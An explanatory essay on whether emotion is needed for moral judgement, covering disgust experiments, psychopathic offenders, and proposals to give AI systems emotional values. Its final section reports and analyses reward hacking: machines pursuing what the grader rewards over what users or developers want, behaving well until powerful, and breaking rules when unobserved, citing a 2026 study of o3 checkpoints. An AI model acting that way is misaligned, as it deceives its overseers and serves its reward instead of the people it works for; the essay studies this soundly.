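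They then ran the first experiment online with 736 students and again found no effect. More of these students were liberal than conservative, and cleanliness influenced neither group more than the other. Schnall objects that nobody can check whether people working online concentrate on the words. This might explain the online result, but not the failures in the laboratory.

### What incidental disgust can tell us

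Strohminger (2017) argues in *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* that these failures do not refute sentimentalism, because the experiments could never have shown what people wanted them to show. Psychologists studied incidental emotion, such as a juror's nausea from a bad egg sandwich, and drew conclusions about integral emotion, such as her horror at a description of rape. Hardly anyone had checked whether the two work alike.

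Incidental disgust and integral emotion might affect moral judgement differently, partly because they begin at different times. An experimenter produces incidental disgust before the participant knows what anyone has done, whereas integral emotion can begin only once she has learned something about the act. Emotion directs attention, and people's moral judgements depend on the order in which they receive information, so the same feeling could have different effects depending on when it begins.

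Strohminger's other main objection applies even to experiments that work. Sadness can make people do worse in a mathematics exam, but that doesn't mean people normally use sadness to do mathematics. Incidental disgust also changes how much people enjoy paintings and cartoons. So even if a bad smell did make people judge theft more harshly, it would not follow that disgust, or any other emotion, is a normal part of judging theft. Strohminger adds that one could argue the opposite, that a stray emotion may have the most influence on tasks that don't normally involve emotion, because no other emotions compete with it there.

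A simpler explanation for why incidental disgust might have little effect is that people know where it comes from. In a pilot study by Schnall, Haidt and colleagues, participants put their arms into a gooey substance and judged no more harshly afterwards. The researchers suggested that the goo was such an obvious source of disgust that people discounted the feeling. This is plausible, and it would not apply to integral emotion, since a juror has no reason to discount her horror at the crime. But Landy and Goodwin point out that any failed experiment could be explained this way unless someone specifies in advance how much disgust is too much. The explanation also fits poorly with the bitter drink experiment, where the source of the disgust was obvious but the original effect was huge.

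Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman came closer to testing integral emotion in 2011. They wrote dilemmas in which someone could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest. If the strongest feeling decides, people who feel more disgust than sympathy should say that the person must refuse. But the best predictor of people's verdicts was which choice they thought would cause the least harm. This counts against the idea that a simple contest between feelings decides the verdict, but it does not show that the verdicts were free of valence, since the prospect of a serious harm also has a bad valence.

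Researchers have also tested whether easily disgusted people make harsher moral judgements. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023) pooled results from 72,443 people in *Specificity Versus Generality* and found a correlation of 0.23. But this may have little to do with disgust specifically. *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* reports that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts moral judgements, and that easily disgusted people judge even non-moral things more extremely. Strict moral standards may also make people more easily disgusted. Landy and Goodwin suggest that people with strict standards notice more body odour and dog mess, because other people's bad behaviour often causes them, and so feel disgust more often. Strohminger also warns that a lasting tendency to feel an emotion can have different effects from a passing episode of it.

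Anger may matter more than disgust. Avramova and Inbar describe an experiment in which people watched a video of a man beating up a teenager and then judged unrelated cases of negligence. Angrier people recommended harsher punishment if they had heard that the attacker escaped justice, but not if they had heard that he was punished. So an emotion can carry over from one wrong to another. But because the carry-over here depended on what people believed had happened to the attacker, we can't tell how much of the extra harshness came from anger and how much from the thought that a guilty man had got away.

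### Whether disgust follows, amplifies or moralises

The claim that disgust follows from moral judgement has held up best. In one experiment, people who had just read about wrongdoing were more likely to complete "REVOL_ING" as "revolting" rather than "revolving", and to choose a cleaning product as a gift to take home. The evidence is imperfect, though, because people often say "disgusted" when they mean angry, and a wrinkled nose may be a deliberate signal of disapproval. In research by Russell and Giner-Sorolla, learning that a wrong was unintentional reduced people's anger but not their disgust. If that finding is right, disgust is a poor guide to blame.

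The claim that emotions amplify moral judgements, which Avramova and Inbar thought well supported in 2013, has lost much of its support. Incidental disgust makes moral judgements very slightly harsher at most, and may have no effect. These findings do not settle whether anger amplifies moral judgements, or whether disgust at an act makes that act seem worse. The claim that disgust can make an innocent act seem wrong rests on judgements of a blameless student and a dozen other results, mostly small, and no experiment in this group establishes it.

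The review *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* (2025) treats the wider question as still under debate and offers several ways to reconcile the experiments with the studies of easily disgusted people and of disgust at wrongdoing.

The participants in these experiments already had moral views, which the experimenters tried to shift for only a few minutes. Even if emotion has little effect over a few minutes, it might still be necessary for learning right from wrong, as Adam Smith's account implies. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in people who seem to have lacked fear and guilt since childhood, especially psychopathic offenders.

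## Moral judgement in psychopathic offenders

Psychopathic offenders feel little empathy for the people they hurt and little guilt about hurting them. Most of them reason normally and know the rules of their society, so they should judge much as others do if reasoning is enough to judge that an act is wrong, and abnormally if people also need such feelings. They also allow a better test of Adam Smith's account than the vmPFC patients, because those patients' brain damage came in adulthood.

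Researchers usually identify psychopathic offenders with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist. *Utilitarian moral judgment in psychopathy* (Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues, 2012) describes how an assessor interviews the offender for an hour or more, reads his file and scores each of 20 traits from 0 to 2. The researchers counted a total of 30 or more as psychopathic. Some of the traits are emotional, such as lack of remorse, while others concern impulsiveness and criminal history, so two offenders with the same score can differ a lot in what they feel.

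Researchers disagree about how much empathy psychopathic people lack. Burghart and Mier (2022), in *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, describe earlier findings as inconsistent, and Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* features a 2025 review of whether psychopathic people lack empathy at all. If their feelings are closer to normal than their reputation suggests, their normal moral judgements are weak evidence on whether moral judgement requires emotion.

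### Hitting a classmate and wearing pyjamas to school

The best-known test of psychopathic offenders' moral judgement comes from research with children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Elliot Turiel began in the 1970s to ask children about acts such as hitting a classmate or wearing pyjamas to school. Children usually say both are wrong. The experimenter then asks whether each would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or at another school with no rule against it. By age four, most children answer that hitting would still be wrong because it hurts somebody, but wearing pyjamas would be fine. Turiel calls hitting a moral wrong because no authority can make it acceptable, and wearing pyjamas a conventional wrong because a teacher can.

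In 1995 James Blair gave a version of this test to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders, all in custody on charges of murder or manslaughter. The other offenders rated moral wrongs as less permissible, more serious and less dependent on authority than conventional ones. The psychopathic offenders made none of these distinctions.

Blair's psychopathic offenders tended to treat conventional wrongs, which most people consider wrong only while somebody forbids them, as if they were moral wrongs. They rated the moral wrongs normally, but they were unusually severe about conventional ones, such as a boy wearing a skirt. As *Psychopaths and blame* explains, they tended to deny that any of the acts could be acceptable, whoever allowed it. We might have expected people without empathy to make the opposite mistake and think that even hitting is wrong only while somebody forbids it.

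Prisoners may call every rule unbreakable because they want to sound reformed. A prisoner might do this to be safe if he cannot tell which rules other people consider unbreakable. He might also do it when he can tell, if he thinks strictness will impress the psychologist, and his answers would then not show a lack of understanding.

*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) raises two other difficulties. Blair's stories were written for children, so adults might do better with adult examples. Also, young people with psychopathic traits tend to judge most acts permissible, and it is unclear why the same lack of emotion would make them too lenient but adults too strict.

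### Learning from other people's distress

Blair's explanation is about how children learn that hurting people is bad. Most children find it unpleasant to see someone cry. A boy who shoves a classmate and sees him cry gets a negative reward, and after this happens several times, the thought of shoving itself has a bad valence. On Blair's theory, a child with psychopathic traits is hardly bothered by the crying, so the thought of shoving doesn't acquire that valence.

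In the earlier example of model-free learning, three punishments of −10 brought the value of shoving down to −8.75. For most children, a classmate's distress could have the same effect. If the distress counts as −1 for a callous child, three instances would bring the value down only to −0.875. He may still learn that teachers punish shoving, but they also punish talking in class, so he would have no reason to put the two in different categories.

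This accounts well for a failure to distinguish the two kinds of wrong, but not for how severely Blair's adults judged. The problem may also go beyond a weak response to distress. *Moral Thinking and Empathy in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Children and Adolescents* (Matthys and Schutter, 2023) describes a study of young offenders in which the more callous ones expected more reward from aggression and gave less weight to punishment. Someone who learns poorly from both punishment and other people's distress has a general difficulty learning from bad outcomes, and a lack of empathy is only part of that difficulty.

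If Blair is right, the deficit should be clearest in judgements about upsetting people. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, Cardinale and Marsh (2015) argue that ordinary moral dilemmas test abstract principles instead. They asked members of the public separately about causing fear and causing physical harm, and found that psychopathic traits did affect judgements about causing fear.

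### Larger samples and sacrificial dilemmas

Blair's result has not held up well in a larger sample. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tested 109 offenders with a forced-choice version of the task, designed to make it harder to give the answers that would look best. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well offenders distinguished moral from conventional wrongs, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did. Aharoni and his colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong. This leaves open whether the offenders in whom feeling is weakest have a deficit that the total score does not show.

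Cima and colleagues gave 21 of Greene's dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. In a separate stress test, the psychopathic group showed no significant rise in the hormone cortisol, unlike the other two groups, which is some evidence that their emotions were blunted. Yet they judged the dilemmas much as the others did, and all three groups accepted impersonal harms more often than personal ones.

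With 14 people, the study could have detected only a large difference. The psychopathic offenders accepted the harm more often than the comparison groups on eight of the 11 personal dilemmas in which it would benefit others, and on four of those eight the gap was 20 to 40 percentage points. Cima and colleagues also set a lower threshold for psychopathy, a score of 26.

Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had mixed two kinds of psychopathic offender. Some have little anxiety and may have been born with weak emotions. Others are anxious and may behave as they do because their emotions are too strong. The table gives the percentage of proposed acts that each group of American prisoners said they would carry out.

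| Dilemmas | Non-psychopathic (24 men) | Psychopathic, anxious (12) | Psychopathic, not anxious (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal | 59 | 79 | 73 |
| Personal | 46 | 49 | 58 |
| Personal, killing one to save several | 61 | 63 | 74 |

Only the psychopathic prisoners with low anxiety resembled vmPFC patients in accepting more personal harms. Low anxiety made no difference among the non-psychopathic prisoners, so it cannot fully explain the result. But the two psychopathic groups did not differ significantly from each other in the main comparison. Both also differed from the other prisoners on impersonal dilemmas, which vmPFC patients judge normally. Some of those dilemmas involved acts such as lying on a tax return, which a prisoner may endorse simply because he wants the money.

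*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, accounting for less than 3% of the variation in those answers. Its correlation with less mature reasoning on tests based on Kohlberg's work was 0.10 and not statistically significant. Across both kinds of test, the average correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. The analysis did not cover the moral/conventional task.

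These figures are strong evidence against the popular idea that psychopathic people have no grasp of morality. They are weaker evidence about severe cases, because only two of the dilemma studies, Cima's and Koenigs's, used Hare's revised checklist with offenders. Most of the others gave questionnaires to students or the public. Marshall and colleagues found no overall difference between types of sample, but they had few samples to compare. They also counted utilitarian answers as a sign of abnormal judgement, which a utilitarian would dispute.

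### Minding the harm less, or valuing the lives more

*Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) reports that the four components of Hare's psychopathy checklist were related to dilemma choices in opposing ways. These effects can cancel out in a total score. Dilemma choices can also be hard to interpret, because someone may accept a killing that saves others either because they care a lot about the people saved or because they hardly mind the killing.

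Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies*, separated these motives by adding dilemmas in which the harm does more damage than it prevents. In one pair of stories, smothering a crying baby saves the townspeople either from being killed or only from forced labour in a quarry. Someone who cares about outcomes should refuse in the quarry case but not in the other, while someone who objects to the harm itself should refuse both times. The two tendencies are

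U = P(refuse | quarry type) − P(refuse | death type)

D = P(refuse | death type) / (1 − U)

where U measures concern for the outcome and D measures the objection to harm. On average, the 1,170 young participants refused 68% of the time in the first type and 54% in the second. A person with exactly those rates has U = 0.68 − 0.54 = 0.14 and D = 0.54 / 0.86 = 0.63. Now take an invented participant who refuses 34% and 20% of the time. Her U is also 0.14, but her D is only 0.20 / 0.86 = 0.23. She accepts far more sacrifices without caring any more about the outcome.

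Wu and colleagues found this pattern in people with callous, manipulative traits, who objected less to harm but were no more concerned about outcomes. People with impulsive, antisocial traits also objected less to harm, but were somewhat more concerned about outcomes. These results fit the idea that the objection to harm comes from emotion. However, the participants rated themselves online, and some of those who scored high for callousness may have feelings well within the normal range.

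### What sentimentalists and rationalists infer

Prinz, who thinks that judging an act wrong requires a sentiment of disapproval, concludes from Blair's work that psychopathic people lack normal moral concepts. In his view, when they say that stealing is wrong, they are reporting what other people call wrong. Shaun Nichols instead thinks that people learn rules from their society and also have feelings about certain things, such as suffering, regardless of the rules. When a rule forbids something they already find upsetting, they treat the rule as more serious and less dependent on authority. On this account, a psychopathic offender would know the rule against hitting but not find hitting upsetting.

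To test this, Nichols used a rule about disgust instead of harm. Participants read about a dinner guest who spits in his water before drinking it. They tended to say this would be wrong even if the hosts allowed it, and easily disgusted people were especially likely to say so. But Royzman and colleagues found that most people think such bad manners do harm others. When they measured proneness to disgust two weeks before asking about the spitting, it no longer predicted whether people would treat the rule as independent of authority, whereas belief in harm did. That weakens Nichols's case that feeling gives rules their special status. Blair's adults don't fit his account neatly either, since they gave rules about clothing this status even though no feeling seemed to support it.

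Rationalists can explain the same offenders' moral judgement by faults in their reasoning. The philosopher Joshua May argues that psychopathic people have problems with attention, planning and learning from mistakes as well as with feeling, so any faults in their moral judgement need not come from missing emotion. Aharoni's finding about IQ gives this a little support. Jeanette Kennett compares psychopathic people with autistic people, many of whom have trouble with empathy but care a great deal about doing right. In her view, psychopathic people lack a concern to act on reasons. A sentimentalist can answer that autism mainly makes it hard to *recognise* what others feel, and that autistic people who learn they have hurt a friend may be as upset as anyone.

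Kennett's position does not require psychopathic people to judge normally. Like Prinz, she and Cordelia Fine think that psychopathic people "do not mean what the rest of us mean" by moral words. Victor Kumar takes a middle position, that they partly grasp moral concepts and make "proto moral judgments". The philosopher Neil Levy goes furthest, arguing that they see hurting someone as no worse than double-parking and so may deserve no moral blame. But Blair found that psychopathic offenders judged hitting to be as serious as other offenders did, which is hard to reconcile with Levy's description.

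Cima and colleagues offer a simpler reading, that psychopathic people know what is wrong but don't care. This reading addresses a puzzle that Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) describe, that psychopathic people have normal moral knowledge but behave abnormally immorally. If this reading is correct, it contradicts Hume's premise that moral opinions move people to act. Sentimentalists can keep the premise by denying that people who aren't moved to act really make moral judgements. But if they rule out all such people by definition, no offender's answers could count as evidence against their view.

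Even if psychopathic offenders made normal moral judgements, this would not show that moral judgement needs no valence. They want money and status and dislike prison, so their thoughts have valence in Byrnes's sense, but they may lack the valence that most people attach to someone else's suffering.

### Separating what people know from what they care about

Another possibility is that people need emotion to acquire moral concepts but not to apply them. In its simplest form, this idea predicts that people who have been callous since childhood should make poor moral judgements as adults, and on most tests they don't. But a child can also learn moral concepts from people who feel the emotions he lacks. A colour-blind boy can learn from his family that ripe tomatoes are red, and a callous boy could learn in the same way that stealing is wrong. Adam Smith's account would then survive, because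 the rule would still come from somebody's feelings.

Unfamiliar cases would help to test this. Just as the colour-blind boy will misjudge a fruit that nobody has described to him, someone who has only learned moral verdicts from others should misjudge a kind of cruelty that no rule yet covers. If psychopathic offenders judged such cases normally and gave good reasons, it would be hard to argue that they were repeating what they had heard.

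SPSP's *Do juvenile offenders have different morals?* describes broader abnormalities in moral judgement in young offenders with psychopathic traits than those seen in adults. These offenders may learn the rules late because they lack the feelings that teach other children early, or they may just get better at giving acceptable answers as they grow up. To find out which, researchers would need to test callous children repeatedly into adulthood, using questions whose answers are hard to fake.

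A more direct approach is to ask people both what they think and what society thinks. Someone who does not know the rules should get society's view wrong, while someone who knows them but disagrees should describe society's view correctly and give a different one of his own. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes an online study of Americans that used this approach and found signs of both ignorance and disagreement. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy and colleagues (2013) tested judgement and choice of action separately in French students. Psychopathic traits affected only what the students said they would do. This result agrees with the lorazepam experiment and with Cima's reading.

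However, saying that one would push a man off a bridge is not the same as doing wrong. It is also hard to infer indifference from offenders' crimes. In Cima's study, 35% of the non-psychopathic offenders were held for murder, compared with 29% of the psychopathic ones. A better experiment would ask offenders whether it is wrong to cheat a partner, then give them a chance to cheat one for money. If the psychopathic offenders condemned cheating as firmly as the others, in both familiar and unfamiliar cases, but cheated more often and felt no worse afterwards, that would be good evidence that they know cheating is wrong and don't care. Some writers on artificial intelligence fear that highly intelligent machines without moral feelings would also know right from wrong and not care.

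## Hibbard's proposal to give machines emotional values, and later designs

One response to that fear is to give machines feelings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote *Creating Friendly AI*, once thought this would be the easy part of building an intelligent machine. In August 1997 he posted an "official prediction" that computers would have emotions equivalent to ours long before they could reason as well as we do.

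His main reason was that dogs have emotions but only humans have sophisticated general reasoning. He argued that emotions have been evolving for far longer and are simpler and less flexible. He compared them to vision. In an old story, an AI pioneer tells a student to solve vision in a summer, which was far too optimistic. Scientists later made real progress on vision, but in 1997 they had almost no idea how general reasoning worked. Yudkowsky thought nobody had built an emotional computer only because nobody saw a profit in it.

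By late 2026, AI systems have proved theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades, but nobody has "completely cracked the problem of emotion". Yudkowsky expected reasoning to come first. Language models do represent emotion concepts, which they learned from human writing, but no engineer designed these representations to work as emotions.

The prediction assumed that engineers would have to understand an ability before they could build it. Instead, they got machines to reason by training them on huge amounts of text and rewarding correct answers. Defining what a machine should do to earn a reward for compassion is much harder. A long evolutionary history is also weak evidence that a mechanism is simple, because the mechanism has had time to become complicated. Yudkowsky himself allowed that emotions might coordinate the rest of the brain, as Cosmides and Tooby think. If so, emotions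 would be hard to build separately from the rest.

### Human happiness as the machine's reward

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001) of the University of Wisconsin–Madison starts from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. He objects that laws are always ambiguous and someone has to interpret them, and he worries about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in the laws that govern it. In his view, an intelligent machine has to learn, and to learn it needs values that make some results good and others bad. Emotions supply these values in humans, so he proposes giving machines an emotion too, an unconditional love for all people.

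Hibbard uses "emotion" to mean whatever reinforces behaviour, which is closer to an innate drive than to anger or guilt. His design would work the same way whether or not the machine felt anything.

First, engineers would train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then wire this recogniser into a much more intelligent machine as its source of reward. It would reinforce any behaviour that made people happy and discourage any that made them unhappy.

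Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them. If a machine persuades a girl to study medicine, she may not be glad of it for 15 years. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, Hibbard suggests that the machine should simulate the consequences of its actions and learn from the happiness it predicts, much as a chess player thinks ahead. The machine would acquire a value function for human happiness.

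Hibbard recognises that a machine that maximised people's average happiness would have a reason to let unhappy people die, or to kill them. If four people have a happiness of 8 and a fifth has a happiness of 3, the average is 7, but it rises to 8 if the fifth person dies. He instead models the machine's values on a mother's love for her children, because she values each child and gives most attention to whichever one needs it. He also wants the machine to have no self-interested values, except those it acquires to serve people better.

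### Smiles and things that look like smiles

Yudkowsky came to think that this design would destroy the world. In a 2006 draft of a chapter on the risks of AI, he asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. He explains the objection most fully in *Magical Categories*, which begins with a story he admits may not be true. Army researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorts another 100 photographs perfectly, but when the Pentagon tests it, it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

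The examples could not have ruled this out, because any set of examples fits many rules. A picture made of four squares, each black or white, has 2⁴ = 16 possible versions, and there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort those versions into two groups. If a teacher labels ten of them, the other six can still go in either group, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 ways of sorting that agree with every label. Yudkowsky's example, a black-and-white image 256 pixels wide and high, has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible versions, so no teacher could label more than a tiny fraction of them.

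Hibbard's recogniser would learn from examples of smiling people, frowning people and perhaps some cats and cars, but no molecular smiley faces. Whether it classified a molecular smiley face as a smile would depend on how it generalised. People reject the molecular smile partly because they know what they want the machine to do. Yudkowsky thinks moral concepts are especially hard to learn this way, because new technology creates cases that the examples don't cover. For example, pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off life support is murder.

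His second objection applies even if the machine sorts faces perfectly. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work, but once it is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles. One of his readers added that a machine clever enough to foresee this would have a reason to behave well at first to win its programmers' trust.

### Hibbard's replies

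In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that the smiley-face scenario contradicts itself, because its machine is clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He added that he had never proposed using the kind of network in the tank story.

Yudkowsky (2006) answered by email that a neural network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake about the tanks. The mistake looks foolish only to someone who knows what the programmers wanted. In a later message he distinguished discriminating from classifying. Any computer can tell that two pictures differ, but that ability does not determine which of them it will count as a smile.

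Hibbard (2006) replied that people largely agree about how to classify things, and that a machine could learn to classify as they do if it was rewarded for agreeing with them. He had already given up wiring in a finished recogniser. In his 2004 design, one set of processes keeps learning what human happiness is, with people's agreement as its reward, and another learns how to behave, with human happiness as its reward. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, since the machine could now manufacture things that resembled people saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

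In an email of 7 June 2006, Hibbard also revised how the machine should add up happiness. It should count a dead person as being as unhappy as anyone can be, and give unhappiness more weight than happiness. In the earlier example, if the lowest possible score is 0, the fifth person's death now lowers the average from 7 to 32/5 = 6.4. This removes the reason to kill unhappy people. But Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, objected that the machine could simply find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on.

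Hibbard answered that the machine should aim at long-term life satisfaction. Most people would not say that someone in permanent ecstasy had this, and the machine would agree. Powell said he himself would leave people's brains alone because he cared about what they said they wanted, whereas Hibbard's machine cared only about whether they were happy. Hibbard replied that what people say is part of how they express their emotions. He wondered whether the machine would also need gratitude, guilt or shame, but thought strong sympathy and liking would probably be enough for it to develop a moral system.

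### Knowing what people mean and pursuing what is rewarded

Hibbard was right that a machine could learn to classify much as people do. Language models trained on vast amounts of human writing can distinguish a smiley face from a happy person, although Yudkowsky had told Hibbard, "You cannot throw computing power at this problem". Their classifications are less certain to match ours in cases that nobody has yet considered, such as Yudkowsky's example of life support before its invention.

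But Hibbard was wrong to see a contradiction in a highly intelligent machine that makes smiley faces. A machine can understand what its makers meant and still pursue whatever its training rewarded, much as a psychopathic offender may know that stealing is wrong and not care. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) found a similar tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

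Lack of knowledge can't explain this result, because the researchers had told the models what each party wanted. The result supports Yudkowsky's second objection, about how a machine obtains its reward, more than his first, about how it sorts pictures. It doesn't show that such a machine would harm anyone. Hibbard could also reply, correctly, that a good enough recogniser would give no reward for a smiley face or a wired-up smile, but the recogniser would have to detect every trick that an increasingly capable machine could find.

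### A guilt score for a military robot

Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a much more modest system that runs, at least in simulation. In *An ethical adaptor*, Arkin and Ulam (2009) used a variable they called guilt to change how an armed robot behaves during a mission. This variable supplements what the team call an ethical governor, which blocks any attack that breaks the laws of war, such as one on a cemetery. The guilt variable deals with attacks that the governor permitted but that turned out worse than expected.

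Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the procedure:

1. Before firing, the robot estimates how much harm it will do to civilians and buildings.
2. Afterwards it estimates the actual harm, using its sensors and reports from people on the ground.
3. If the actual harm exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin, the robot calculates an amount of guilt and adds it to a running total. Criticism from its operators can raise the total too.
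4. Each class of weapon has a limit, which is lower for more destructive weapons. When the total passes a limit, the robot loses that class of weapon for the rest of the mission.
5. At the maximum it loses all its weapons, though it can still do jobs such as reconnaissance.

The amount of guilt from one attack is

G = a × (Σ σₖβₖ + τ − θ)

where βₖ is the amount of each kind of harm and σₖ is its weight. The term τ comes from the operators, and θ is a threshold set for each robot. The factor a, between 0 and 1, is lower for more important missions.

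In the team's demonstration, a robot helicopter bombs an enemy unit after predicting no civilian harm, but the strike kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The calculation leaves out τ and θ.

| Kind of harm | Weight | Amount | Weight × amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties on its own side | infinite | 0 | 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target justified | 50 | 1 | 50 |
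| Building damage beyond what the target justified | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The sum is 77, and a is 0.75 for a mission of medium importance, so the guilt is 0.75 × 77 = 57.75 out of a maximum of 100. The robot loses its bombs and has to use missiles against the next target. It kills more civilians, its total guilt reaches the maximum, and it loses its remaining weapons. A second attack identical to the first would also have reached the maximum, since 2 × 57.75 = 115.5.

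Arkin and colleagues chose these numbers arbitrarily, to show that the program works, but the formula itself has odd consequences. The two deaths account for only 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 points. Nearly all the rest comes from harm beyond what the target justified. If the robot had forecast both deaths and its rules had allowed them, they would have added 1.5 points at most. On a mission of high importance, a is 0.5 and the same attack produces only 38.5 points. A person might also decide that an important mission justified killing civilians, but we would not expect that to halve her guilt about each death.

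The team say that the robot does not feel guilt as a human might. Sznycer thinks the purpose of guilt is to repair harm, but the variable doesn't do this. The robot can't apologise or compensate anyone, and it gives civilians no more weight in its next forecast. The designers planned a review after each mission that could add new prohibitions, but they had not built it.

Events follow the order Price described. Rules and damage estimates determine that something has gone wrong, and guilt follows. So even if the robot behaved impeccably, that would not be evidence that emotion produces moral judgement. The mechanism is still useful for safety, because it takes weapons away from a robot whose forecasts have proved unreliable.

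Arkin did not claim to have built a moral agent. In the U.S. Army's *Seeking the ethical robot*, he says there is no way to give such systems human moral reasoning any time soon. He also did not know whether the military would use the design. He told the journalist Paul Hyman that researchers hand in a project and "get little or no feedback".

### Sympathy and the wish for approval

Arkin's robot follows a formula that its designers wrote for one situation. Steve Byrnes wants to find the reward circuits behind human kindness and put something like them into a machine that learns for itself. The machine would be a future "brain-like" artificial general intelligence. It would learn as he thinks people do, but its programmers could give it any reward function they liked. He thinks that without special care it would turn out like a ruthless sociopath.

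Byrnes describes four social rewards in humans. He would give a machine only sympathy and approval, leaving out the two that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights. In his July 2026 post *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he considers what such a machine would do.

Sympathy alone resembles Hibbard's proposal, and Byrnes expects it to fail in much the way Powell said Hibbard's would. A machine that wanted only to increase people's pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. *Social drives 1* adds that because other people's suffering is unpleasant to see, sympathy gives us a reason to help them but also a reason to look away, or to persuade ourselves that they are fine or don't matter. A machine with the same reward might prefer not to find out who was suffering.

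Byrnes thinks people restrain themselves mostly because they want approval. Most of us would not slip a happiness drug into a friend's coffee, because we would be ashamed to be someone who did that. Approval differs from the rewards engineers normally use, as he explains in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*. Suppose a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following a rule. Byrnes thinks the robot will learn to want to be *noticed* following rules, and will break them when nobody is looking. But a person gets some of the reward just by imagining what her friends would think, so she can take pride in being honest even when she is alone. For a machine to work like this, its reward would have to depend on what it was thinking as well as what it did.

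A machine that took pride in honesty would have a reason not to fake smiles, which addresses the weakness Yudkowsky found in Hibbard's design. But Byrnes is unsure whether such pride would last in a machine far more powerful than the people around it. He presents the problem as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself being caught. A superintelligent machine could find lies that nobody would catch, and if it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into admiring it. The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody can brainwash a cartoon character. The pessimist answers that people with unchecked power often do behave badly, so pride may need occasional contact with others who can object.

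The machine would also have to sympathise with the right things. Byrnes thinks people have inborn detectors for other humans, which respond to faces, voices and ways of moving. These work well for family members, but they also lead some people to worry about teddy bears and others to ignore the suffering of slaves. As in Yudkowsky's smiley-face problem, the machine could misjudge who is happy, but it could also misjudge who counts as a person.

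Byrnes's third worry is that the machine's desire for particular results might slowly overpower its pride in behaving well. He tentatively favours a machine that takes pride in finding out the truth and saying it even when people disagree, and that could then help people work out what to do next. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he says the problem still has no good solution, and in the July post he predicts that the scenario he is preparing for would probably end in human extinction.

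His evidence is also thin. The brain circuit is hypothetical, nobody has built the reward, and he is guessing its effect in a machine from what he thinks it does in people. He accepts that today's language models already behave somewhat as if they wanted approval, because they imitate humans. He doesn't expect such models to become generally intelligent, so his proposals are for a different kind of machine. If he is wrong, it matters more whether language models' imitation of human kindness is robust, and he leaves that question open.

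### Vulnerable robots and convincing ones

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing antisocial robots*, also fear machines that act like sociopaths. They object that most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise or display emotions but leaves out affect. They want robots to be vulnerable and to have to maintain their own condition, so that harm is bad for the robots too and they can learn to treat harm to others as bad. Damasio co-wrote the paper, and the idea follows his view that feeling depends on the body.

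Hibbard would have thought this dangerous, because he wanted machines to have no interests of their own. The proposal also needs a further step, from "this is bad for me" to "this is bad for you, so I mind". The researcher Beren Millidge argues that this step comes naturally to any system that learns to predict its own rewards, since another person's pain resembles one's own. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that brains can easily attach different feelings to similar things, as when someone likes feta and dislikes tofu. A robot could know what it is like to be damaged and still not care when someone else is hurt. Psychopathic offenders dislike being hurt but care little when others are, which suggests that Byrnes is right.

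In *Moral Appearances*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2010) doubts that robots need real emotions to take part in moral life. He accepts that robots have no feelings and that one that merely followed rules would be "psychopathic". But he thinks engineers might build robots that convincingly appear emotional and moral. He finds this less troubling than it sounds, because we can't directly check what other people feel and rely on appearances with them too.

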